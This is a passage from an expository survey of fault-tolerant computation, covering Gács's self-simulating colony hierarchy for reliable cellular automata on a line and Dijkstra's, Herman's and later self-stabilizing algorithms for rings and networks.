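Some automata preserve the statistics of a random pattern in which each cell's state is drawn independently from the same distribution. Marcovici and Taati (2026), in *Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful*, prove that in any number of dimensions, every such automaton with positive rates forgets its initial state exponentially fast. The time a finite region needs to forget grows only with the logarithm of its diameter. In two or more dimensions, though, no algorithm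 can determine from an automaton's transition probabilities whether it belongs to this class.

A rule that retains information at one noise rate can lose it at much lower rates. Marsan and colleagues constructed such a rule on a line. Each cell runs Gács's rule together with a counter that erases the cell's stored information every k steps. Faults also create signals that travel right and set the counters they pass to the same value. When faults are very rare, these signals synchronise stretches of more than k cells. The cells in each stretch are then erased simultaneously, so no information can cross it. At the higher noise rate, faults keep the counters out of step, and the scattered erasures are few enough for Gács's rule to repair.

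Toom was dissatisfied with the complexity of Gács's automaton and looked for simpler memories by changing the model. In one attempt, the cells on a ring hold real numbers modulo M, and each repeatedly averages its neighbours' values. The memory is the number of times the values wind round from 0 to M in one trip around the ring. Gács reports that on a ring of L cells this number survives for an average time of at least about exp(cM³)/L, where c is a constant. This guaranteed time grows rapidly with M but shrinks as the ring gets longer, whereas for Toom's two-dimensional rule it grows exponentially with the side of the grid.

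Toom also tried letting cells disappear, so that the cells on either side became neighbours. A simple rule can then erase a large island of 1s even under noise. On an ordinary line, where the cells stay in place, nobody has found a simple rule that does this reliably.

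## Gács's automaton: reliable computation on a line

Cells at the end of a long island cannot tell from their neighbours which way to move the boundary. The GKL rule handles this by carrying information from one end of the island to the other, but Gács points out that nothing protects that information from new faults on the way. He concluded that keeping even one bit on a line requires long-range organisation, in which different cells do different jobs. Faults damage this organisation as well as the data, so the cells have to keep repairing the organisation too.

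Boris Tsirelson had already built a line that keeps a bit in this way, but it needs three kinds of components, which change over time according to a plan that faults cannot affect. In 1978 Georgii Kurdyumov suggested how identical cells might maintain such a plan themselves. According to Gács, most researchers found the presentation too tentative to take seriously, but he made it his starting point. It led to his 1986 automaton, which refuted the positive-rates conjecture and can run any program.

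### Colonies

Gács's automaton divides the line into colonies, blocks of Q neighbouring cells. Each cell's state consists of several fields. The address field holds the cell's position in its colony, from 0 to Q − 1. The age field counts the steps of a work period, from 0 to U − 1, and then starts again. These two fields let a single rule give cells different jobs at different places and times. For example, the rule can make the cell with address 5 copy a symbol at age 40.

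Suppose each cell also holds a copy of the bit the line has to remember, and once per work period the colony votes and writes the result into all its cells. Gács notes that this is not much better than three-cell majority voting. If faults change the bit in more than half of a colony within one work period, the vote writes the wrong bit into every cell. The neighbouring colonies probably still have the right bit, but using them to correct a whole colony requires coordination on a larger scale.

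Gács's solution is to make each colony behave like one cell of a second automaton, which corrects errors among colonies just as the first corrects errors among cells. The second automaton's cells also form colonies, which behave like the cells of a third automaton, and so on.

In a small example from Gács, each cell has 12 bits and each colony has 31 cells. Five bits of a cell hold its address, and one information bit holds part of the state of the simulated cell. The simulated cell also has 12 bits, so the information bits of the first 12 cells in the colony can hold its state. Five of those bits are the simulated cell's address in a colony of 31 simulated cells. That larger colony takes up 31 × 31 = 961 real cells and simulates one cell at the third level.

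For instance, one colony occupies cells 47 to 77 and is number 17 in its larger colony, counting from 0. Cell 55 holds its own address within the colony, 8, but not the colony's number. Cells 47 to 51 hold that number in binary, one digit each. Because higher-level addresses are spread across many cells, cells with a fixed number of states can carry any number of levels, and an infinite line can start with infinitely many.

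### One work period

The small example stores each bit once, so a single fault can corrupt the simulated state. To withstand one fault, Gács adds more fields and stores the simulated state three times, in the first, middle and last third of the colony. A work period then goes as follows:

1. The colony takes a majority vote among the three copies and puts the result in a workspace field.
2. The two neighbouring colonies do the same, and the cells pass these results along the line into the colony.
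3. From the three strings, the colony computes the next state of the simulated cell and stores it in the first third of a holding field.
4. The colony repeats steps 1 to 3 twice more and stores the results in the middle and last thirds of the holding field.
5. In the last step of the work period, every cell copies its part of the holding field into its information field.

The repetition limits the harm one fault can do. If a fault spoils the second computation, the middle copy of the new state may be completely wrong, but the other two are right, and the votes in the next work period remove the error. A fault in an address or age field does no lasting harm, because the cell can restore the field from its neighbours. For example, a cell between addresses 7 and 9 must have address 8.

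Two faults can defeat this scheme. If one spoils the first computation and another spoils the second, two of the three copies are wrong and the simulated cell enters a wrong state. If the faults occur in successive work periods, and the first leaves one copy wrong and the second changes a bit in another copy, the vote on that bit gives the wrong value.

### Why reliability grows with each level

The second automaton suffers a fault when the simulated cell enters a wrong state, which takes at least two faults in the same colony at about the same time. A colony has QU opportunities for a fault in one work period, one for each cell at each step, so Gács puts the probability of two or more faults in one period at the order of (QUε)².

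The recursion ε′ = (Cε)² illustrates this, with C = 10⁴ and a first-level noise rate of 10⁻¹⁰. A colony of 25 cells with a work period of 400 steps would give this value of C, although real colonies have to be much larger.

| Level | Real cells per simulated cell | Real steps per simulated step | Fault probability per simulated step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 25 | 400 | 10⁻¹² |
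| 3 | 625 | 160,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 4 | 15,625 | 64,000,000 | 10⁻²⁴ |

Multiplying both sides of the recursion by C² gives C²ε′ = (C²ε)², so each level squares the quantity C²ε. If this quantity is below 1, which here means that ε is below 10⁻⁸, it shrinks and faults become rarer at every level. Above that threshold it grows, and a noise rate of 10⁻⁷ becomes 10⁻⁶ at the second level, 10⁻⁴ at the third and 1 at the fourth.

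The higher levels are only useful if their more reliable states also correct the cells below. To remember one bit, each colony therefore writes the bit of its simulated cell into all of its own cells. If a burst of faults reverses the bit throughout one colony, the result is a single wrong cell at the second level, which its second-level colony corrects like any other. The first-level colony then writes the correct bit back into its own cells.

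Gács proves that the line keeps its bit by following this chain downwards. To bound the probability that a given cell is wrong after t steps, he picks a level so high that one simulated step lasts more than 3t real steps. For t = 1,000,000, this is the fourth level in the table. The simulated cell at this level still has its initial bit unless it has already suffered a fault. Each lower level has the right bit if the level above does, unless the correction between them fails. The probability of error is therefore at most the fault probability at the top level plus the sum of the failure probabilities of the corrections. Gács chooses the parameters so that each of these two terms is below 1/6, however many levels there are, so at any time each cell has the right bit with probability above 2/3.

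### How a rule can contain its own description

The second automaton needs its own colonies, votes and repairs, as does every automaton above it. The simplest arrangement is for the automaton to simulate itself, so that every level follows the same rule. But a colony needs a description of the rule it simulates, which here is the rule its own cells follow.

Gács builds the program for self-simulation into the transition function that every cell follows, because faults change the states of cells but not this function. The program could instead be stored in the cells. A universal automaton can simulate any other if each colony holds the other automaton's transition table in a program field and looks up the simulated cell's next state there. If that field held the universal automaton's own rule, the automaton would simulate itself. But faults could alter a stored program, and the colony would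 then run smoothly under the wrong rule.

This is possible even though a rule cannot contain a full copy of itself, which would have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on. Programmers routinely solve the same problem when they write a program that prints its own text. Suppose the rule is a program in a simple language with one special instruction, which makes a cell write the symbol of the running program whose position equals the cell's address. This instruction is short, however long the program is. When a colony carries it out, cell 0 writes the first symbol, cell 1 the second, and so on, until the whole text is in the workspace. The colony then interprets the text to compute the simulated cell's next step. If that step includes the special instruction, the colony finds the required symbol in the text it is already interpreting. The cells write the text again in every work period,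 so errors in it do not last.

The simulated state and the program must also fit into the colony. Addresses grow by only one bit each time the colony doubles in size, so a large enough colony has room for everything.

In the 2001 construction, the levels are similar, but cells at higher levels have larger states because they hold more data. Each level can also simulate a universal automaton, so the fixed program does not limit what the line can compute.

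### Damage that looks like valid structure

Several faults close together can destroy a colony's addresses and ages as well as its data. The recursion above assumes that a simulated cell follows its rule again after a fault, but the cell cannot do so if its colony no longer exists. Gács therefore calls the simple version of the idea flawed.

Some damage to the structure is easy to detect because the addresses or ages of neighbouring cells don't fit together. These conflicting cells become vacant, meaning their sites count as empty. The cells next to the gap then rebuild the missing part if they can do so consistently.

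Other damage creates no inconsistencies. This example follows one by Gács. Each colony has ten cells, the digits are addresses and the dots are vacant sites.

```
before   0123456789012345678901234567890123456789
after    0123456789.....0123456789.....0123456789
```

Faults have removed the two middle colonies and put a single colony halfway between where they were. Every cell in it fits its neighbours, and its data may be intact. The gap on each side is too small for another colony, and the cells beside a gap cannot determine whether they belong to a correct colony or a misplaced one. Gács compares such damage to viruses and cancer. The damage is extremely rare at any given place, but on an infinite line it is always happening somewhere.

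A local rule that destroyed the misplaced colony from outside would also destroy healthy ones, so the misplaced colony has to take part in its own removal. Gács therefore treats it as a legitimate colony that simulates a second-level cell, though this cell is 15 sites from each of its neighbours instead of 10. He extends the definition of a cellular automaton to allow cells that are irregularly spaced and can appear and vanish, so the second-level rule applies to this cell too. The cell can then become vacant because it conflicts with its neighbours, and its colony dissolves. If a whole colony of colonies is out of place, the third level has to deal with it.

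Fragments of broken colonies are another problem because they take up space that new colonies need. Under the 2001 rule, a gap that does not close promptly grows until nothing is left of the broken colony, and the neighbouring colonies can then create a new one in the empty space. Gács proves that, some time after any damage, every cell belongs to a complete colony or descends from one, except for cells that are starting new colonies by themselves. He calls this the messiest part of the repair.

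This is why Gács describes a large part of the problem as self-stabilization, recovery from "a mess of arbitrary size and content". Self-stabilization usually assumes that faults stop, but on Gács's line they stop only locally and for a while, so each repair must be complete before the next burst is likely. Second-level damage requires at least two separate compact bursts at the first level within a limited region of the recent past, so the squaring argument also works for bursts.

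### What the theorems guarantee

Gács proved two main theorems in 1986. The first is that there is a rule on a line with two stable histories that differ at every cell and every step. At low noise, the information about which history the line started with is therefore never lost, which refutes the positive-rates conjecture. The second is that a line of this kind can also carry out arbitrarily large computations reliably. The only condition on the noise is the limit on joint faults from Toom's theorem, so the noise can be biased.

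Larger computations need more levels. A simulated computation with N cells and L steps has NL opportunities for a fault, and it will probably run without a fault if NL times the fault probability is small. In the illustration above, a computation with NL = 10²⁰ can run at the fourth level, with 15,625 real cells for each simulated one. If NL is 10³⁰, it needs the fifth level and 390,625 cells. The exponent of the fault probability roughly doubles at each level, so the number of levels grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of NL. The extra space and time in the 1986 construction therefore grow as powers of log(NL).

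The input is encoded outside the noisy line, but this step does not do the line's computing for it. Gács points out that the encoding just applies one fixed, simple code repeatedly, and that an ordinary computer could do it in time proportional to the length of the encoded input.

The 2001 construction uses much less space. Each level would at least triple the number of cells if it stored everything three times. Gács replaces the three copies with a Reed–Solomon code, which adds 2t check symbols to a block of data and can correct any t wrong symbols. With t = 1, a block of 1,000 data symbols needs only two check symbols. The share of check symbols falls fast enough from level to level that the shares have a finite sum. An infinite line can therefore store an arbitrary sequence, one symbol per cell, and each symbol is wrong at any given time with probability at most a constant times ε.

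On a ring of N cells, the guarantee eventually expires. The bound on the error probability has an additional term,

t × ε^h(N), with h(N) = N^(c / log log N),

where t is the time and c is a constant. The exponent h(N) grows faster than any power of log N but more slowly than any power of N. The guaranteed memory time is therefore shorter than the theoretical maximum, which is exponential in N.

The next table compares the overhead of reliable computation in different dimensions. Gács's two-dimensional automaton also has a hierarchy of colonies, but Toom's rule makes the repairs simpler.

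| Construction | Extra space | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Gács–Reif array, three dimensions | factor of log²(NL) | none |
| Gács's hierarchy on a plane | constant factor | factor slightly above log²(NL) |
| Gács's line, 1986 | power of log(NL) | power of log(NL) |
| Gács's line, 2001 | constant factor | factor of (c log L)^(5 log log log L) |

The saving in space comes with a time factor, given in the last row, that eventually exceeds every fixed power of log L. The result of the computation is also easier to read than in 1986, because the user only has to look at the right cell instead of decoding it. The answer is undefined if the user looks too early, but once a symbol of it has appeared, that symbol doesn't change.

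The Gács–Reif array requires the size of the computation to be fixed in advance. Gács also sketches a way to avoid this. The computation starts at a low level and moves up to the next level after a set number of steps, before a fault at the current level becomes likely.

### No common clock and no prepared hierarchy

The cells in the 1986 automaton all update together. In the 2001 paper, Gács proved corresponding theorems for cells that update at irregular times. In the main version, the time between consecutive updates of a cell lies between 0.5 and 1, except with small probability. Another theorem extends the results to the usual model, in which each cell has its own random clock. This was the first construction on a line without a common clock; an earlier one used a plane. The lack of a common clock makes almost every part of the repair harder. For example, a colony has to read neighbours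 that are at different stages of their work, and a repaired cell needs an age that fits the cells on both sides.

For short inputs, the 2001 paper also removed the earlier theorem's requirement that the whole hierarchy be present at the start. In the self-organizing version, every cell starts in the same state, which contains the input. With the help of random choices, some cells start new colonies, which later group into larger ones, building the hierarchy as the automaton runs. At any moment, different regions of the line have reached different levels.

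During this process the memory is less secure. On an infinite line, the probability that a given cell shows the wrong output at time t is at most a constant times

ε + min(t²ε, t^(−0.4)).

For ε = 10⁻¹², the second term reaches its maximum of 0.01 at t = 100,000, then falls slowly to 0.0001 at t = 10¹⁰. The line is safe well before this peak because few faults have occurred, and well after it because most regions have become well organised.

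### Checking the proof

In the 1986 paper, which has 64 pages, Gács warned that the proof would be more complex than readers expected. The 2001 paper gives more detailed proofs and has 223 pages. In its acknowledgements, Gács thanks the logician Robert Solovay for finding important errors in parts of a draft, and Lawrence Gray, who gave up his anonymity as a referee to discuss the paper with him at length.

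Gray also wrote a 44-page reader's guide, which the journal printed immediately before the paper. In it he presented a simplified version of the automaton and acknowledged that many people had doubted the result. In 2024 Gács released a further expanded version of his paper. Researchers now treat the conjecture as refuted, and some build new results on the theorem.

No one appears to have run the complete automaton on a computer. Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024), in *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*, ran part of Gray's version, in which each cell reads five neighbours on either side. Each of their cells has 293 bits and so 2²⁹³ (about 10⁸⁸) possible states, the number that Głuchowski and Menz give for Gács's rule. A colony has 271 cells and a work period has 128 × 271 = 34,688 steps, so QU is about 9.4 million. By the rough recursion used earlier, the hierarchy would need a noise rate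 below about 10⁻¹⁴.

The simulation repairs addresses and ages but does not simulate higher levels. Normally, each cell takes a majority vote among the addresses and ages implied by its five right-hand neighbours. If these are inconsistent, a flag in the cell's state makes it use the left-hand neighbours instead. In the examples without new faults, a damaged stretch shrinks from its left end, while the flags spread left to the edge of the colony and then disappear from the right.

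Masumori and colleagues report that after 500 steps of noise the line recovered fully at an error rate of 50% but not at 60%. These figures can hardly be noise rates per cell per step. A rough calculation suggests that if half the cells received random states at every step, fewer than one in ten would have the right address after four steps. The claim that Gács's automaton is stable under any amount of noise is wrong, because the theorems only cover low noise rates. Some runs at 60% are more informative, because all the addresses ended in the right order but had moved along the line. This damage looks like valid structure, and the lowest level of repair cannot undo it.

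Masumori and colleagues also found errors in Gray's guide. They corrected one rule that required a cell to use its absolute position on the line, which no cell has, and two others that each needed the other's result first. They found no easy fix for a rule, needed for higher-level simulation, that requires a cell to read a distant cell in its colony. Gács's own construction does not have this problem. The sizes they chose would also prevent self-simulation, since each of the 271 cells contributes one bit to a simulated state that needs 293 bits.

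### A Turing machine that survives faults

Ilir Çapuni and Gács adapted the hierarchy to a single-tape Turing machine. In a cellular automaton, all the cells work on repairs at once, but a Turing machine has only its head to carry out both the computation and the repairs. A fault can also send the head in the wrong direction or put it into a wrong state in the middle of a repair. But symbols on the tape do not decay while the head is elsewhere.

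*A Turing Machine Resisting Isolated Bursts of Faults* (2013) describes a machine that withstands fault bursts of limited length if they are far enough apart. *A Reliable Turing Machine* (2021), by the same researchers, removes this restriction. It describes a universal machine that carries out arbitrarily large computations even though every step may go wrong with a small constant probability. The input has to be encoded with a simple code that depends on the input's size.

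### Simpler rules and intermediate noise

Gács proved that his automaton works at sufficiently low noise. Every cellular automaton forgets its starting state when the noise rate is close enough to 1. A rule can have more than one threshold between retaining and forgetting its starting state. The rule with erasing counters that Marsan and colleagues constructed in 2025 has at least two, because it also forgets its starting state at very low noise.

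The proof uses Gács's theorem as a black box. It shows that at the intermediate noise rate, the erasures, which hit each cell every k steps, are spread out enough to satisfy the theorem's condition on joint faults. This noise rate is 1/ln ln ln k, so k must be enormous. Even if Gács's automaton tolerated a noise rate of 0.1, k would have more than 10⁹⁵⁶⁵ digits. The result shows that such behaviour is possible but gives no reason to expect it in rules of a practical size.

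Marsan and colleagues do not know whether their own rule has only two transitions, or how many Gács's automaton has. Nobody has determined how either behaves for most intermediate noise rates. Marsan and colleagues also ask which sets of noise rates can be exactly those at which some automaton forgets its initial state.

The other main question is whether a much simpler rule could work. Gács found it surprising that, as far as anyone knew, keeping one bit on a line takes all the organisation needed for general computation. No one has proved that it must. In 1986 Gács remarked that some principles behind his construction resemble those of biological or social organisation, and that the proof would help explain why they matter if no simpler solution existed.

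## Dijkstra's token ring: recovery from any starting state

Gács's line has to repair itself while new faults keep occurring. If the faults stop, much simpler machines can recover, even after every one of them has been corrupted. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra found the first example in 1973.

Dijkstra started with mutual exclusion, the problem of ensuring that only one of several processes uses a shared resource at a time. This is easy if all the processes can read and write a common memory that records whose turn it is. Dijkstra wanted to know whether machines that see only their neighbours could do the same and also recover from any wrong state. All the designs he knew could stay in a wrong state for ever. In *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973), he describes alternating for months between looking for a solution and trying to prove that none existed. A year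 later he published three solutions in a two-page paper, *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974). He declined to discuss whether they were useful, but he had heard that a system of two computers sharing resources used the first one a few weeks after its discovery.

### Privileges, daemons and legitimate states

Each machine in Dijkstra's ring has a finite number of states. A machine has a privilege when its own state and those of its neighbours meet a certain condition. It may then move to a new state that depends on the same information. Later writers often call the privilege a token. Exactly one machine should have it at any time, and it should travel round the ring, reaching every machine in turn.

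The machines may run at different speeds, so Dijkstra introduced an imaginary scheduler, the daemon, that decides which machines move next. A central daemon picks one privileged machine at a time. A distributed daemon picks any number of them to move at once, including all of them at every tick of a common clock. A daemon may also be unfair and ignore a machine for as long as others are privileged. A proof of recovery has to cover every sequence of choices the daemon could make.

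Dijkstra required four things of the legitimate states, the ones that count as correct operation:

- At least one machine is privileged in each of them.
- Every possible move leads from one legitimate state to another.
- Every privilege occurs in at least one legitimate state.
- Some sequence of moves leads from any legitimate state to any other.

Researchers now call the second condition "closure" and recovery from any starting state "convergence." The first condition excludes the copying row described earlier, in which one chosen cell keeps its state and the others copy from the left. That row fails because no cell can move once all the cells agree.

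### The K-state algorithm

Dijkstra's first solution joins the copying row into a ring and makes the chosen machine a counter. The N + 1 machines are numbered from 0 to N, and machine i holds a whole number x[i] from 0 to K − 1. Each machine reads only its left neighbour, which for machine 0 is machine N.

- **Machine 0** is privileged if x[0] = x[N]. Its move is to add 1 to x[0], going back to 0 after K − 1.
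- **Every other machine** is privileged if x[i] ≠ x[i − 1]. Its move is to set x[i] to x[i − 1].

Suppose there are four machines, K is 5 and all of them hold 4. Only machine 0 is privileged, and it moves to 0. Machine 1 then differs from its left neighbour, so it copies the 0, and machines 2 and 3 do the same in turn. When the 0 reaches machine 3, machine 0 is privileged again and moves to 1. Throughout this run the ring contains at most two values, and when it contains two, the privilege is at the boundary between them.

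In the next example, faults have left all four machines of the same ring privileged. The last column shows which machine a central daemon picks.

| Moves so far | Values of machines 0 to 3 | Privileged | Next to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 0 3 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 0 3 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 0 3 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 0 3 3 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 0 0 3 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
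| 6 | 4 4 0 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 4 4 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 4 4 4 | 0 | 0 |

After five moves only one privilege is left, and from then on it circulates normally. The daemon did not select machine 1 until then, although machine 1 was privileged from the start.

### Why the ring always recovers

The proof has four steps, which assume a central daemon and, for now, more values than machines.

1. **Some machine is always privileged.** If none of machines 1 to N is privileged, each holds the same value as its left neighbour. So all the values are equal, x[0] = x[N], and machine 0 is privileged.
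2. **The number of privileges never rises.** A machine that moves loses its privilege. The only other machine that reads its value is its right neighbour, so a move can create at most one new privilege. Once there is just one privilege, there will always be just one.
3. **Machine 0 keeps moving.** While it stands still, machine 1 can move at most once, machine 2 at most twice, and so on. The others run out of moves after at most 1 + 2 + … + N of them. Since someone is always privileged, it must then be machine 0, and even an unfair daemon has to pick it.
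4. **Machine 0 eventually produces a value that no other machine holds.** With more values than machines, at least one value is missing from the ring at the start. The other machines only copy, so machine 0 is the only source of new values, and since it counts through all of them it must reach a missing one. It cannot move again until machine N holds this value too. Machine N can get it only from machine N − 1, which can get it only from machine N − 2, and so on back to machine 0. By the time machine 0 is privileged again, every machine holds the new value, and the ring is in a legitimate state.

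In the example, 4 is such a value. The ring recovered before 4 had gone all the way round, because the old values happened to merge first.

### How many values, and how many moves

Four machines can use four values instead of five. When machine 0 is privileged, it has the same value as machine N, so the N + 1 machines hold at most N different values. If there are N + 1 possible values, at least one is missing from the ring.

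Under a central daemon, N values are enough if the ring has at least three machines. In *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K=N* (1999), Jaap-Henk Hoepman considers machine 0 just before its second move. Machine N must have copied its current value from machine N − 1, and when it did, machines 0, N − 1 and N all held that value. The N + 1 machines then held at most N − 1 different values, so at least one of the N values was missing. Hoepman presented this as a correction to common belief, since the 1974 paper states the algorithm for K > N. However, Dijkstra's 1973 argument already works for K = N.

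Fokkink, Hoepman and Pang (2004) showed in *A note on K-state self-stabilization in a ring with K=N* that one value fewer is not enough. With four machines and only two values, the daemon can keep three machines privileged forever. Starting from 0 1 0 0, machines 2, 1, 0 and 3 move in that order and produce 1 0 1 1. This is the same pattern with 0 and 1 swapped, so the same sequence of moves can repeat.

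Under a distributed daemon, N values are no longer enough. Four machines with three values can start at 0 2 1 0, where all of them are privileged. If all move at once at every step, the ring goes to 1 0 2 1, then to 2 1 0 2 and back to 0 2 1 0, and all four machines stay privileged.

In the most demanding case, a machine reads its neighbour in one step and writes its own value in a later one, when the neighbour may have changed. Each machine then effectively holds two values, its own and its last reading of its neighbour, so *Dijkstra's Self-Stabilizing Algorithm in Unsupportive Environments* treats a ring of n such machines as a ring of 2n machines under a central daemon.

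| Scheduler | Enough values for n machines (n at least 3) | For four machines |
|---|---|---|
| Central: one machine moves at a time | n − 1 | 3 |
| Distributed: any number move at once | n | 4 |
| Separate steps for reading and writing | 2n − 1 | 7 |

Dijkstra's 1973 proof also leads to a bound on the recovery time. He colours blue the first new value that machine 0 produces, every later value of machine 0, and every copy of a blue value. All other values are white. Machine N starts with one white value and can receive at most N − 1 more from the machines between it and machine 0. So after at most N moves, machine 0 cannot move again until machine N holds a blue value. The blue values that machine 0 has produced by then are all different, so if its latest one has reached machine N, all the machines hold the same value.

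Machine 0 therefore moves at most N times before the ring reaches a legitimate state. Between two moves of any other machine, its left neighbour must have moved, so each machine moves at most once more than the one before it. This gives a total of at most

N + (N + 1) + … + 2N = 3N(N + 1)/2 moves.

That is 18 moves for four machines and 14,850 for a hundred. The number of moves can in fact grow quadratically. If a hundred machines start with a hundred different values and the daemon always picks the privileged machine with the highest number, recovery takes 4,851 moves. Karine Altisen, Pierre Corbineau and Stéphane Devismes have since determined the exact worst case, with a computer-checked proof in Verimag's *PADEC* library.

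Counting moves overstates the waiting time if the machines work in parallel. Suppose that every privileged machine moves at each tick and K is greater than N. From tick N onward, machine N holds the value machine 0 held N ticks earlier. Machine 0 can have moved at most N times since then, too few to return to the same value, so the two agree only if machine 0 has not moved at all in that time. Machine 0 therefore moves only when the whole ring agrees, which must happen within another N ticks. A ring of a hundred machines (N = 99) recovers in at most 198 ticks.

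The algorithm's drawback is that each machine needs more memory as the ring grows. Dijkstra's other two solutions need only four and three states per machine, however many machines there are. In both, a machine reads both neighbours, and two machines differ from the rest. In the three-state version, an ordinary machine copies either neighbour if that neighbour's value is one ahead of its own, counting modulo 3, and the privilege travels back and forth along the line instead of round the ring. The 1974 paper has no proofs. Dijkstra published one for the three-state version in *A belated proof of self-stabilization* (1986).

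### Why one machine must be different

Dijkstra described the discovery that the machines could not all be identical as crucial. Take four identical machines in the states a, b, a, b. Machines 0 and 2 are in the same state and have neighbours in the same states, and the daemon can let one move and then the other. Machine 0's move doesn't affect machine 2 or its neighbours, so machine 2 makes the same move. The daemon then does the same with machines 1 and 3. After each pair of moves, opposite machines are again in the same state, so if one is privileged, the other is too, and the ring never settles into having exactly one privilege. This happens even though the daemon is fair and gives every machine its turn.

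The argument works whenever the ring can start as several identical arcs of at least two machines each, so the number of machines cannot be prime. In a ring of five, the only repeating pattern has all the machines in the same state, and a single move destroys it. James Burns and Jan Pachl proved in 1989 that a ring of identical machines can stabilize if their number is prime. Several tokens cannot be evenly spaced on such a ring, so there is always an irregularity that the rule can use. The number of states per machine in their basic protocol grows as the square of the ring's size. The result depends on a central daemon, because five identical machines that start in the same state and always move together will stay identical forever.

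A weaker guarantee is possible for identical machines on a ring of any size. *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization* (2007) proves that a known protocol is weakly stabilizing, meaning that from every state some sequence of moves leads to a legitimate one. Each machine counts modulo m, where m is the smallest whole number that does not divide the size of the ring. A machine has a token if its value is not one more than its left neighbour's, and it moves by changing its value to one more than its left neighbour's. For a ring of four, m is 3. With no tokens, the values would rise by 4 in one trip round the ring, but the total rise must be a multiple of 3, so at least one token always exists. Two tokens merge if one waits while the other catches up, but a hostile daemon can keep them apart for ever.

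### Herman's coin tosses

Ted Herman's 1990 protocol replaces the special machine with coin tosses. It has an odd number N of identical machines in a ring, and all of them act at every tick. Each machine has one bit and can read its left neighbour's.

- If the two bits differ, the machine keeps its bit.
- If they are the same, it has a token. It tosses a coin and, with probability ½, flips its bit.

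Flipping the bit passes the token to the right. If a machine keeps its token and receives another at the same tick, both vanish. The bit changes an even number of times around the ring because it has to return to its starting value. A ring with an odd number of machines therefore always has an odd number of pairs of neighbours that agree, so the number of tokens can fall from five to three to one but never to zero. With probability 1, only one token eventually remains.

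Researchers took 25 years to find out how long this takes. Herman proved that the expected time is at most of order N² log N, and mentioned an unpublished improvement to order N². In 2005, Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan showed that a ring with three equally spaced tokens needs exactly 4N²/27 steps on average, and conjectured that no other starting state takes longer. Bruna, Grigore and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture* (2015). For 99 machines, the worst-case average is 1,452 steps.

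The method is to find a quantity that falls by at least 1 per step on average until one token is left. The expected time can then be no more than its starting value. For three tokens with gaps g₀, g₁ and g₂ between them, which add up to N, the quantity is

V = 4g₀g₁g₂ / N.

In one step, each token independently either moves one place or stays. A move shortens the gap in front of the token and lengthens the gap behind it, so neighbouring gaps tend to change in opposite directions. The product of the three gaps therefore falls by N/4 on average, and V, which is 4/N times that product, falls by exactly 1 on average. Because the gaps have a fixed sum, V is largest when each gap is N/3, which gives V = 4N²/27.

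Extra tokens need more collisions, but they also start closer together. With more tokens, the corresponding quantity falls faster than necessary, so it gives too high a bound. Bruna and colleagues corrected it by subtracting a term that involves five gaps at a time, and showed that the result never exceeds 4N²/27.

Recovery takes much less time when a limited number of errors hits a ring that had already stabilized. According to *On Stabilization in Herman's Algorithm* (2011), the expected time is then only of order N. For example, on a ring of 99 machines, a single flipped bit can create two adjacent tokens on the opposite side from the original one. The gaps between tokens are then 1, 49 and 49, and the formula gives an average recovery time of 97 steps.

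### Checking locally, then correcting or resetting

In Dijkstra's ring and Herman's ring, each machine follows the same rule in legitimate and illegitimate states. Following this rule removes errors without a separate step to detect them. Designing such a rule takes ingenuity, and each new task usually needs a new proof.

A more general method starts from the fact that many tasks are locally checkable, meaning that whenever the network's state is wrong, at least one machine can detect this from its own state and its neighbours'. Suppose that the machines have to form a tree to collect messages at a root. Each machine stores which neighbour is its parent and how many links it is from the root. The root stores 0, and every other machine must store one more than its parent. If every machine finds that its own numbers fit, the parent links must form a tree, because the distance would have to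 keep rising around a closed loop. The token ring is not locally checkable, because when two tokens are far apart, the machines near each one detect nothing wrong.

A machine that finds an error can respond in two ways. One is local correction, which works if repairing one place does not keep breaking another. The usual proof again relies on a quantity that can only move in one direction. *The R(1)W(1) Communication Model for Self-Stabilizing Distributed Algorithms* (2025), by Kakugawa, Kamei and colleagues, uses this method for matching, where machines have to pair up with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours are left. Each machine either points to a neighbour or is free. For example, a free machine with a free neighbour pairs with it, and a machine that points to one pointing elsewhere switches to an available neighbour or becomes free. The number of pairs never falls, the number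 of mistaken pointers never rises, and each move improves at least one of these counts. With n machines there are at most n/2 pairs and n mistaken pointers, so the network finishes after at most 1.5n moves. The algorithm needs machines that can write to a neighbour's memory as well as read it. The paper also describes a randomized way to simulate this with ordinary messages.

The other response is a reset. The machine that detects an error starts a wave of messages that returns every machine to a fixed starting state, and the original program begins again. Baruch Awerbuch, Boaz Patt-Shamir, Varghese and others developed general versions of both methods in the early 1990s. A programmer can use a reset to make a program self-stabilizing even if it only works from a correct start, provided that neighbours can detect its errors. The reset protocol must itself recover from any starting state,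 since faults may leave it halfway through a reset that no machine started. However, one corrupted machine can wipe out the work of the whole network.

### Repairing a broken colouring

Nazim Fatès, Irène Marcovici and Siamak Taati studied cellular automata on infinite grids where neighbouring cells must have different colours. Faults change the colours of finitely many cells and then stop, and a local rule has to restore a valid colouring. They found such rules for every number of colours except three.

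With two colours, the only valid patterns are the two chequerboards, and an island of one inside the other has errors only at its boundary. Swapping the colours on every other cell turns the chequerboards into all 0 and all 1. Toom's rule then removes the island as it would any other.

Five or more colours allow a more direct repair, because a cell has only four neighbours and so always has a free colour, one that none of them has. Two neighbours that change at the same time could still take the same colour, but the following rule prevents this. A cell is faulty if it has the same colour as its northern or eastern neighbour. A faulty cell changes to a free colour only if neither of those two neighbours is faulty. Two neighbours can never change together, because one of them would be the other's faulty northern or eastern neighbour. Each change removes a fault and creates none. The faulty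 cells on the outermost north-eastern diagonal always change immediately, so the damaged area loses at least one diagonal per step, as an island does under Toom's rule.

Three colours are harder because a mistake may have no local repair. In this block no colour fits the centre, although all the other cells differ from their neighbours:

```
0 1 2
1 ? 0
0 2 1
```

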